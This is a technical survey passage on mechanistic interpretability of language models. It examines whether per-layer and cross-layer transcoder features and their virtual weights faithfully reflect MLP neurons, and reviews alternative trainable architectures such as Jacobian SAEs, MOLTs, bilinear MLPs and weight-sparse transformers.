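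Real examples can fall between these cases. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in the graph from per-layer transcoders, while the CLT graph had Copenhagen features only in layer 1. Most of that path looks like repetition. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other over several layers, and the CLT graph leaves this out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful if the original model does work this way.

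Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of this problem in the weights of two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron of the original model, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. They consider this preliminary evidence that connections across layers are unfaithful. Like the other results, this one is ambiguous, because a feature that correctly combined neurons from several layers would also resemble each of them less.

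### The MIT licence

The most detailed case concerns the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder and got a different explanation from each.

With per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features combine to produce the answer. One promotes forms of the same word, such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs of that form. A few direct connections from words in the licence seem to add the memorised part. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and makes a small correction for the memorised text.

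The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell", but that feature depends mainly on features in layers 0 and 1 that identify individual tokens or are active on almost any text. The graph has no counterpart to the features for lists of verbs. The graph therefore implies that the model looks up the passage without using general grammar.

Lange and colleagues tested the verb-list features on new text. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 prompts written to contain such lists, and in none of 20 control prompts. Moderately reversing the features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence, the same intervention changed the predictions to forms like "publishing" and "licensing".

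The features therefore respond to a general pattern and can affect the prediction on this passage. This counts against the CLT's explanation, but it doesn't prove that the model normally relies on these features here, because pushing a model's activations along a direction can change its output even if that direction usually has little effect. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT might be right in this case and that the per-layer transcoders might have added structure that the model doesn't have. Olah's datapoint feature shows that per-layer transcoders can add such structure, although in that example they added memorisation rather than general grammar.

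Broader tests don't show a clear advantage for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues made small changes to activations in the original model and in replacement models built from per-layer or cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), then compared the responses. Both kinds of transcoder matched the direction of the original's response about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster over the following layers. If CLTs take shortcuts that per-layer transcoders avoid, the effect on this test is small, or other errors offset it.

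### Does a different mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

In the online discussion of the work, one reader argued that faithfulness matters only when it affects predictions about unfamiliar inputs. He suggested testing the XOR network on values other than 1 and −1 to see whether the CLT fails there. Lange liked the test but replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. Two systems might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same answer for every input, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other.

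The XOR network itself gives a good illustration. Four ReLU units in one layer are enough for an exact shortcut:

i′ = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

This is simpler than the CLT that Lange and colleagues trained, but skips the same step. It matches the original on the 16 training inputs and on every input whose values are all between −1 and 1.

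| Values of a, b, c, d | Original | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9, −0.9, 0.8, −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.5, −1.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, with e, f, g and h erased after the first layer | 0 | 1 |

The suggested test would not detect this shortcut unless it included values well outside the usual range, but erasing the intermediate values reveals it. The shortcut works as well as the real mechanism for predicting the network's answers to ordinary inputs. It is not a reliable guide to what happens when part of the network changes, or to whether a model worked through a problem or recalled the answer.

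A second reader pointed out that one layer can compute the function faithfully and asked whether the missing step matters. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps, so a one-layer account of it can't be faithful, even if its outputs are accurate. He sees the purpose of a CLT as showing how the model solved the task, which perfect reconstruction doesn't do.

The same reader found the licence case unconvincing, since it might only show that this CLT missed one feature in the middle layers. Lange answered that missing such features is the fault he means, and that the sparsity penalty encourages it. The penalty does make the fault likely to recur, but we can't tell how often from one passage. A larger CLT might also have learned the missing feature. Lange also mentioned that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which his account doesn't yet explain. If CLTs turn computations into lookup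 tables, memorised text should be the easiest kind for them.

### What the virtual weights describe

In the XOR example, the virtual weights describe the CLT exactly but misdescribe the original network. The CLT has strong connections from its first-layer features to the final answer, while the original has no direct connection from the first layer's inputs to that answer. The original's answer depends on the connection from the intermediate values to the second-layer neuron, and the CLT has no active second-layer feature that could represent that connection.

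The usual checks on a weight wouldn't reveal the error. The CLT's features are active when the final answer is true, so a check for joint activity would support their connections to that answer. Removing one of these connections would make the CLT's answer worse, so the connection would also count as effective and helpful. Retraining from another random start might not reveal the error either, because the same penalty would favour the same kind of shortcut.

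Steering experiments can also miss a difference in mechanism. Suppose a CLT feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the output of layer 2 may help cause the output of layer 3, so adding both decoder vectors to a running model could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by fixing the changed MLP outputs in advance over a range of layers. Within that range, the experiment imposes the CLT's predicted effects on the original model, so it would not detect a shortcut that lies entirely inside the range.

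Per-layer transcoders leave less room for this kind of error, because each feature reads the residual stream just before the MLP sublayer it helps replace. But one of the two features that a weight connects can still be something like a datapoint feature.

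## Comparing transcoder features with the neurons they replace

The true circuits of a large language model are unknown, but anyone with its weights can look up its neurons. If a transcoder feature reads and writes in nearly the same directions as one neuron, its virtual weights are close to connections in the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such features in the 13 open transcoders mentioned earlier, which include two cross-layer transcoders and cover models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These neuron-like features are a minority of each transcoder's features but account for much of its activity. Most of the other features are hard to connect to anything in the MLP.

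### Two directions for each gated neuron

The comparison needs one input direction per unit, and a gated neuron has two. Its activation is

a = σ(g) u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so a ≈ g u. When g is clearly negative, the neuron is nearly off. Strong activations are therefore positive or negative depending on the sign of u, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found the two signs about equally common. To a first approximation, a small change in x changes a by its dot product with

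u w_gate + g w_up

If u is close to g, this vector points along w_gate + w_up. If u is close to −g, the activation becomes more negative along w_gate − w_up. The researchers therefore treat each neuron as two units. One reads w_gate + w_up and writes the neuron's output vector w_out, and the other reads w_gate − w_up and writes −w_out. Text that drives a neuron to +9 may have nothing in common with text that drives it to −9, so counting both as one unit would make the neuron look more polysemantic.

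The MLP's neurons can be made sparse by keeping only the k largest activations on each token, with k usually between 32 and 128, and setting the rest to zero. The pruned MLP then has the form of a narrow transcoder, but its fixed weights are less informative than a transcoder's. A gated neuron's response to an input is multiplied by its gate value g, which varies from text to text, so the dot product of a source's output weights and the neuron's input weights doesn't by itself determine how much the source contributes.

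### How many features match a neuron

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the vectors of the same signed neuron. Chance can't explain such matches. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 signed neurons per layer and a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, so a random vector's best match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. Using a threshold of 0.6, the table shows how common neuron features are at two thirds of the depth of several models.

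| Model | Features in the layer | Share of features | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 164,000 | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 32,000 | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features make up a larger share of the dictionary in larger Gemma models mainly because those models have more neurons, while the transcoders stay the same width. Neuron features' share of activations is much higher than their share of the dictionary because they are active, on average, over ten times as often as other features.

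These figures come from a favourable layer and the looser threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, neuron features account for more than half of the activations in seven of the 13 transcoders, averaged over the whole second half of each model. Their share rises from 22% in the first half to 53% in the second in Gemma 3 4B, but falls from 26% to 14% in Qwen3 1.7B.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's activation predicts well whether its neuron feature is active. The median AUC was at least 0.977, so in the median case, ranking tokens by the neuron's activation places a random token with the feature active above a random token without it about 98% of the time. On Gemma 3 4B, the features were active about a third as often as their neurons, so a feature usually covers only part of what its neuron responds to.

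Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of the feature nodes for eight of the nine transcoders tested. In the first third, they make up at most 33%.

### Replacing the MLP with its own strongest neurons

If so much of a transcoder's activity follows single neurons, the neurons might do the job alone. Simply deleting the weaker ones works badly. On Gemma 3 4B, the output of the remaining neurons had a larger squared error than guessing the average, probably because this model normalises each MLP's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected the output y of the pruned MLP with one trained linear map per layer:

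ŷ = W y + b

The matrix W starts as the identity. The corrected neurons are the replacement mentioned earlier, which had lower KL divergence than transcoders but more unexplained variance for Gemma 3 4B. The researchers found the same pattern in their other models. Adding more trained terms reduced the unexplained variance but not the KL divergence.

The comparison favours the neurons because training W directly reduced KL divergence as well as squared error, while the transcoders had no comparable correction. Training GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's predictions also lowered their KL divergence. A fairer test would give both replacements the same map and the same training. The correction also changes the weights to be interpreted, because it replaces each neuron's output vector w_out with W w_out.

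With 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher attribution-graph replacement scores than pruned neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not.

### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a circuit needs many more neurons than dictionary features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers" and measured how strongly it preferred "like" to "likes". They kept the k units that contributed most to this preference and set all others to their average activations. The score was

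faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the difference between the two verbs' logits, and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole preference. About 200 neurons came close to this, and setting those neurons to their averages removed almost all of the preference. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

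Two changes account for most of the difference from earlier comparisons. Many earlier studies used the MLP's output vector as the neuron baseline, but the coordinates of that vector have no special role. Using the activations inside the MLP made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method then closed the remaining gap with SAEs. In the 2024 greater-than test, however, transcoder features still did better than individual neurons, so the result may also depend on the task and on how researchers select the units.

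Arora and colleagues also repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups similar to the steps in the cross-layer transcoder graph, and changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top prediction. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

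The hand-picked neurons make this circuit look simpler than it is. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that complete neuron circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily. They also used SAEs rather than transcoders. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a related case for neurons, based on interpretability benchmarks. Neither result shows that a list of fixed weights between neurons would be readable, since a small circuit for one task can still use different connections on different texts.

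### Agreement with the MLP's Jacobian

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether transcoders respond to their input as the MLP does by comparing the two Jacobians. They used a measure from Lindsey and colleagues called alignment, which is the cosine similarity of the two matrices after each is flattened into a vector. Each active feature adds its own term to the transcoder's Jacobian, so they could also test neuron features and the other features separately.

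The layer-22 transcoder of Gemma 3 4B had the alignment of 0.3 mentioned earlier. The alignment was the same with only the neuron features and about 0.05 with only the other features. In late layers of six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, the same number of pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder, close to the best possible score for a matrix of that rank.

Part of the neurons' advantage is automatic, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum with one term per neuron. But the test doesn't rule out features that combine neurons. If a feature's decoder vector d and encoder vector e have length 1, its alignment is

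dᵀ J_MLP e / ‖J_MLP‖

The numerator is how far the MLP's output moves along d when its input moves a small distance along e. A feature that faithfully combined ten neurons should also produce this movement. Most non-neuron features evidently produce little, except in the last few layers, where they produce more for reasons the researchers can't explain.

Even an alignment of 0.3 is low, because the best rescaling of a matrix with that alignment accounts for only 9% of the sum of the squared entries of the MLP's Jacobian. Jacobian matching, which Olah tried in a toy network, would penalise this mismatch during training.

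### Retraining from another random start

A feature that reflects something in the MLP should usually reappear when the dictionary is retrained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAE features often don't. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

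By this rule, 42% of the roughly 32,000 features in an SAE on Pythia-160M were shared, as were 30% of the roughly 131,000 in one on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these features were easy to describe. One, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a description score of 0.87 out of 1 but a similarity of only 0.10 to its partner.

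Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with 64 active features per token on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if its similarity to some feature in the other run was above 0.7 on both sides.

| Features in the dictionary | Recurring | Neuron features | Both | Recurring, not neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
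| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recur when the transcoder is retrained, at every dictionary width. The share of other features that recur falls from 9% in the smallest dictionary to about 1% in the largest. In the largest dictionary, recurring features supply only 13.7% of activations, so most of the features active on a typical token would be different after retraining.

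Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that the 22,000 features are close in number to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons, but fewer than half of these features are neuron features. Widening the dictionary from 32,000 to a million features adds about 9,300 recurring features that don't match a neuron. These are a small share of the million, but they are evidence against the idea that wider transcoders only rediscover neurons.

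In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 features recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features had no matching neuron. A TopK transcoder trained with the same code had 28,000 recurring features and 14,000 neuron features. The paper's claim that only neuron features recur is therefore too strong for JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope 2 uses.

Training time may also matter. The TopK transcoders were trained on about 500 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the Pythia SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues propose in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that this overlap be reported as a standard measure, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Reporting it would at least reveal such differences between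 training recipes.

### Distance from the random start

Many TopK features may fail to recur because training hardly changes them. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the random initial encoder vectors of a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features to the trained ones. For neuron features, the median cosine similarity between the two was close to zero, so training had typically changed their direction completely. For the other features, the median was 0.48, and many were above 0.8. The cosine similarity of two unrelated vectors in 2,560 dimensions would rarely exceed 0.06. Neuron features are active more often and so receive more training, but this didn't fully explain the difference.

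In a JumpReLU transcoder with the same initial scale, most of the active features turned far from their starting directions, including those that matched no neuron. The features that stayed close were mostly inactive. This fits the higher number of recurring JumpReLU features, although the researchers had saved the starting weights of only one such run.

A feature can stay near a random direction and still look meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with encoder or decoder vectors frozen at random values, or with each decoder vector kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and explained 79% of the variance, compared with 0.90 and 85% for ordinary SAEs. Training can evidently do a lot by adjusting thresholds and the remaining free weights. Heap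 et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, also warn that features whose automatic descriptions score highly may not be ones the model computes with.

Since the starting point matters so much, Shabalin and Piotrowski tried neuron initialisation, in which each encoder vector starts as a randomly chosen signed neuron's input direction plus 10% noise, and the decoder starts at zero. After training, 92% of encoder vectors still had a similarity above 0.5 with some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. Training also reached the same loss sooner and left fewer features inactive.

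Random directions also persist through TopK training, so the encoders' remaining alignment with the neurons isn't evidence that the neuron directions are right. The decoders are a better test because they didn't start at the neurons' output directions. In a transcoder with 32 active features per token, about 69% of the features had an encoder that matched a neuron but a decoder that fell short of the 0.6 threshold. Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones improved the KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16, but it worsened the unexplained variance from 0.195 to 0.209 and raised the Jacobian alignment only from 0.225 to 0.238.

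### Addition

Feucht and colleagues had already traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write into a 16-dimensional subspace. Setting those neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 23.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a public dictionary of 131,000 transcoder features for those whose decoder vectors have at least 40% of their length inside this subspace, and found 87. Subtracting these features' contributions from the MLP's output cut accuracy to 30.6%, nearly as far as removing the neurons did. Most of the 87 resemble individual neurons, both in their weights and in the pairs of numbers that activate them.

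Removing the 63 features with decoders closest to the neurons' output vectors reduced accuracy only to 75.2%. Removing just the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers consider them artefacts of incomplete training. But removing both groups lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 do contribute. The two groups may compensate for each other, in which case testing either one alone understates its role.

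The researchers also looked for features that track how far along a line of text the model is, which help it decide where to break the line. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest examples followed the response of a single neuron. Of 142 features that passed a looser filter across all layers, only 27 met the similarity threshold.

### Bigrams and the colour red

Some transcoder features detect word pairs that no neuron detects. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and searched the first six layers for the feature and the neuron that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of the Gemma Scope 2 features on Gemma 3 4B, but for almost none of the neurons.

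A small group of neurons could still detect the pairs accurately, with an average AUC of about 0.99, so the MLP's activations contain the information, though not in a single neuron. The result also depends on the transcoder. On Qwen3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder matched the pair in 2.6% of cases, while one trained to work at several dictionary sizes matched it in 21.7%. Across 113 broader classification tasks, single neurons did at least as well as single transcoder features on every model.

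A later layer of Gemma 3 4B shows how a feature can combine neurons. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons are active in layer 22. One also responds to "transparent", another responds to colours in general, and the third responds to words that sound like "red", such as "teddy". A TopK transcoder has two features whose strongest examples contain only "red". These are the two features mentioned earlier whose decoder vectors resemble combinations of four neurons' output vectors. For one of them, with the neurons labelled by number, the combination is

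d ≈ 0.68 n₅₀₃₉ + 0.38 n₇₄₀₅ + 0.15 n₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09 n₄₁₃₇

The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The transcoder seems to have separated one meaning from several polysemantic neurons, as intended. However, the Gemma Scope 2 graph for the same prompt contained only neuron features at this site, including one with the same mixture of "red" and "transparent". It is still unclear whether the model itself has a "red" unit in this layer.

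Polysemantic neurons are also less of a problem at high activations. In tests where a language model had to match an excerpt to one of two units, it did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts were the units' strongest examples. It did noticeably worse with neurons when the excerpts came from the units' whole range of activations.

### Which virtual weights have a counterpart

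A weight between two neuron features approximates a connection between two neurons, but it can be noticeably inaccurate even when both features meet the similarity threshold. Suppose that two neurons have a weight of 0.10 between them, that all vectors have length 1, and that each feature's vector is its neuron's vector plus a remainder in a random direction. In 2,560 dimensions, a similarity of 0.7 on both sides gives an expected weight of 0.049 between the features, with a standard deviation of about 0.017. At a similarity of 0.9, the expected weight is 0.081 and the standard deviation is about 0.012. Even if both features match their neurons accurately, the weight between them could reproduce an interference weight between the neurons themselves.

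In the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 2.6% of the dictionary in the first half of the model and 7.2% in the second. If the matches are independent, fewer than 0.2% of the weights from the first half to the second connect two neuron features. Among active features, the share is about 12%.

For the remaining weights, at least one of the two features doesn't match a neuron. If that feature also changes when the transcoder is retrained, the weight may have no counterpart in the MLP. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a feature can correspond to something other than a single neuron. For example, the weight from the "red" feature to a later feature is roughly the same mixture of its four neurons' weights, plus a contribution from the rest of the decoder. Such a weight would represent a real connection in a different form.

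Unstable features can also be different descriptions of the same structure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 10% of the features were unstable, with a counterpart in at most 5% of the other runs, but these features occupied much the same subspace from run to run. In an artificial example, they placed 80 true features in unrelated directions and 20 in a single plane. The SAEs nearly always recovered the 80, but the features they learned in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, even though the plane itself was the same in every run.

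If two training runs represent the same plane with different axes, their lists of strongest connections differ even though the underlying connection is the same. Suppose a later feature reads two perpendicular directions in the plane with weights of 0.3 and 0.4. With the other run's axes, the weights might be 0.5 and 0. Both describe a connection of total length 0.5 to the same plane, but only the second makes it look like a single strong weight. Researchers could compare connections between groups of features instead of individual ones.

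This rescues only some of the unstable weights. The shared subspace in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, which is too broad to identify a particular connection. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features had little effect on the SAE's reconstruction or the model's loss, even when they removed four times as many as they had when comparing them with stable features. They studied SAEs, so transcoders might behave differently.

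Failing to find a match for a neuron is weak evidence that its effect is missing. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, with the same architecture and number of neurons. The copy left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but just 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in it. When the copy had a quarter as many neurons, only 6.3% of the originals had a match. Some unmatched neurons still had their effect on the output, because several neurons in the copy together pushed it in the right direction. For example, one original neuron responded to opening parentheses, and a neuron for dashes produced much of its effect in the copy.

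The Jacobian test has a similar gap, because it covers only small changes in the input, with the set of active features held fixed. A virtual weight often matters because it pushes a feature over its threshold, and the researchers tested changes of that size only in case studies such as addition. They also don't explain the recurring JumpReLU features. It would be premature to dismiss those features' weights until someone tests the features against combinations of neurons.

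Nearly all of these results come from dense base models, and most of the detailed tests use one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Many recent open models use a mixture of experts, which divides each MLP into many small networks and runs only a few of them on each token. One such layer in Qwen3.5 35B has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has almost enough features to give each signed neuron its own. A trained transcoder matched only 25.6% of the neurons, or 44.0% with neuron initialisation. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as there are neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for these models.

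## Training methods that aim for weights that can be read

Transcoder training limits how many features are active at once, but not how many other features each one connects to. Pruning connections after training still left the one-layer model of Turner and colleagues with tens of millions of virtual weights. Other researchers have tried to get readable connections by changing how they train either the network that imitates the MLP or the language model. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights of an existing model into simpler pieces.

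### Learning which features to connect

The sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder, mentioned earlier as a possible remedy for shortcuts, has a mask with a 0 or a 1 for every virtual weight. A target feature t receives input only through the weights marked 1:

z_t = σ(Σ_s M_st V_st z_s)

Here V_st is the virtual weight from source s, M_st is its mask entry and σ is the activation function. The formula leaves out biases. Training adjusts the mask along with the features and penalises every mask entry equal to 1, so two features are connected either on all texts or on none.

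The training loss has three other terms. The first is the usual reconstruction error, with each transcoder reading the original model's activations. The second is the reconstruction error when features are computed only from earlier features through the mask. The third keeps the masked version close to the ordinary one. Reading the original activations at every layer makes it harder for the features to depart from the model's computation, but the loss doesn't measure whether the connections match those in the model. A shortcut can also have very few connections. For example, a lookup feature in the XOR network needs only the four inputs.

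In an early implementation on the six-layer Pythia-70M, reconstruction error rose as the number of connections per feature fell. Even with every connection allowed, the error stayed above that of separately trained dictionaries, because mistakes in early layers carried over into later ones. Many features were never active. In a run with about 100 connections per feature, many of the features and their strongest connections made sense, but they were not compared with the largest virtual weights of an ordinary transcoder, so we can't tell whether the mask picked out better connections than ranking those weights by size would have.

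The method also needs a mask entry for every pair of features, so one pair of layers with a million features each would need a trillion entries. Narrow features add connections, since a later feature for animals may need separate inputs from features for elephants, lizards and cats.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the original MLP in place. They train one SAE on its input x and another on its output y, and penalise the strength of the connections between the two sets of features:

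Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

Each J_ij measures how much output feature i responds to a small change in input feature j through the real MLP. With k features active on each side, at most k² entries are nonzero (1,024 when k is 32), which makes the penalty practical to compute. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

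On Pythia-410M, a penalty weight λ of about 0.5 made the Jacobian far sparser but made the model's predictions slightly worse when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the activations. Automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well as those for ordinary SAEs. Stronger penalties did more damage, almost all of it in the output SAE.

A Jacobian SAE doesn't need Jacobian matching, because its connections run through the MLP itself. But training could find directions that make any MLP look sparse. Farnik and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment on a transformer with randomly reset weights. The Jacobian was much less sparse there, and the penalty increased its sparsity by less, so at least some of the sparsity comes from what the model learned.

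An input feature could have a large effect on an output feature despite a small Jacobian entry if the response were strongly curved. To test this, Farnik and colleagues lowered one input feature at a time by 1 (the median activation was 2.5). The Jacobian predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of the pairs. However, most pairs are barely connected, so this percentage could be high even if the predictions are worse for the strong connections, which matter most.

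Farnik and colleagues' method provides better evidence about the original MLP than the masked transcoder does, but it doesn't produce a set of fixed weights. An output feature can depend on different input features on different tokens. The method also covers only one MLP at a time, so it doesn't show how features in distant layers connect.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Sparse connections are of limited use if the features divide up the computation in an unhelpful way. The lookup tables for addition are the standard example. Lindsey and colleagues responded to them with a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT, which replaces the MLP with

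f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) × U_t V_t x

Like a transcoder feature, each transform t has an activation computed from a direction e_t and a threshold b_t. But a feature always writes in the same direction, whereas an active transform multiplies the whole input by a low-rank matrix U_t V_t. The training loss combines the error in the MLP's output with a penalty on each transform's activation, scaled by the size of its matrix.

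Suppose a model stores the last digit of a number as one of ten points on a circle. Adding 6 then means a turn of 216 degrees from any starting digit, so a single transform that is active when the second number ends in 6 could handle all ten. Ten such transforms would cover every pair of last digits, while a lookup table would need 100 features.

Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the same L0, the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The largest of these transcoders had about 10 million features. The comparison favors MOLTs because L0 counts each transform as one unit, even though the transforms had ranks from 32 to 512 and a single one can compute as much as dozens or hundreds of features.

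They also tested whether MOLTs and transcoders compute their outputs the way the MLP does, by comparing their Jacobians with the MLP's on an 18-layer model. MOLTs matched the MLP considerably better than transcoders did at the same L0, and their agreement was more stable as they grew. Some of this advantage exists because a transcoder's Jacobian has low rank.

A MOLT has fixed weights too. For an SAE feature before the layer with decoder vector d_s and one after it with encoder vector e, the weight through transform t is

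e · U_t V_t d_s

Lindsey and colleagues found the pairs with the largest weights hard to interpret, presumably because of interference. They had more success with attribution graphs for single prompts, although some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform connecting a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Imitating the MLP more closely didn't make the weights readable across texts.

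### Bilinear MLPs

A different option is to build language models with an MLP that has no hard-to-trace nonlinearity in the first place. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) argues for this partly on the grounds that transcoders bypass the MLP they are meant to explain. In a bilinear MLP, each neuron multiplies two linear readings of the input:

MLP(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

The symbol ⊙ means that matching entries are multiplied. This is the gated MLP of many current models without the extra nonlinear function on one of the readings. The output along any direction u is

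u · MLP(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ_j (u · p_j) w_j v_jᵀ

Here w_j and v_j are the two directions that neuron j reads, and p_j is the direction it writes. No neuron switches on or off, so the same matrix Q applies to every text. If x is a sum of features with directions d_a and activations z_a, two different features a and b together contribute

z_a z_b × d_aᵀ(Q + Qᵀ)d_b

The last factor is a fixed weight for the pair. If this weight is −0.4 for "not" and "good", and their activations are 2 and 3, the pair changes the output by −2.4.

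Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used such weights to find a small circuit in a language model that flips the sentiment of the predicted token after a negation. They obtained the input and output features from SAEs. The weights can also be analysed without input features, by splitting the symmetric part of Q into eigenvectors q_i with eigenvalues λ_i:

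xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (q_i · x)²

In many cases, only a few terms matter. In classifiers of handwritten digits, keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

Pearce and colleagues ran one test with a known answer. They trained a bilinear network to label an image "true" if it resembled either a hidden target image or the target's negative, then decomposed the weights behind its decision into eigenvectors. One eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. This is a direct test of mechanism, but it uses a rule that a single squared term fits unusually well.

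The method reduces capability only slightly. Pearce and colleagues report the same loss as standard gated MLPs for equal training time and a slightly higher loss for equal data. The main obstacle is that developers have to use the method from the start of training. Interference is also a problem. With 16,384 input features, each output feature has about 134 million pairwise weights, and all of them depend on feature directions that overlap in the residual stream.

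### Transformers in which most weights are zero

Overlap in the residual stream is less of a problem if each neuron uses only a few of the stream's channels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of entries they kept. The training objective was ordinary next-token prediction on Python code.

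Zeros in the matrices also produce zeros among the virtual weights. Suppose that the residual stream has 2,000 channels, and that each neuron writes to four channels and reads from four, all chosen at random. The chance that a later neuron reads from a channel that an earlier one writes to is then only about 0.8%, so more than 99% of the virtual weights between neurons are exactly zero, whereas hardly any would be in a dense model.

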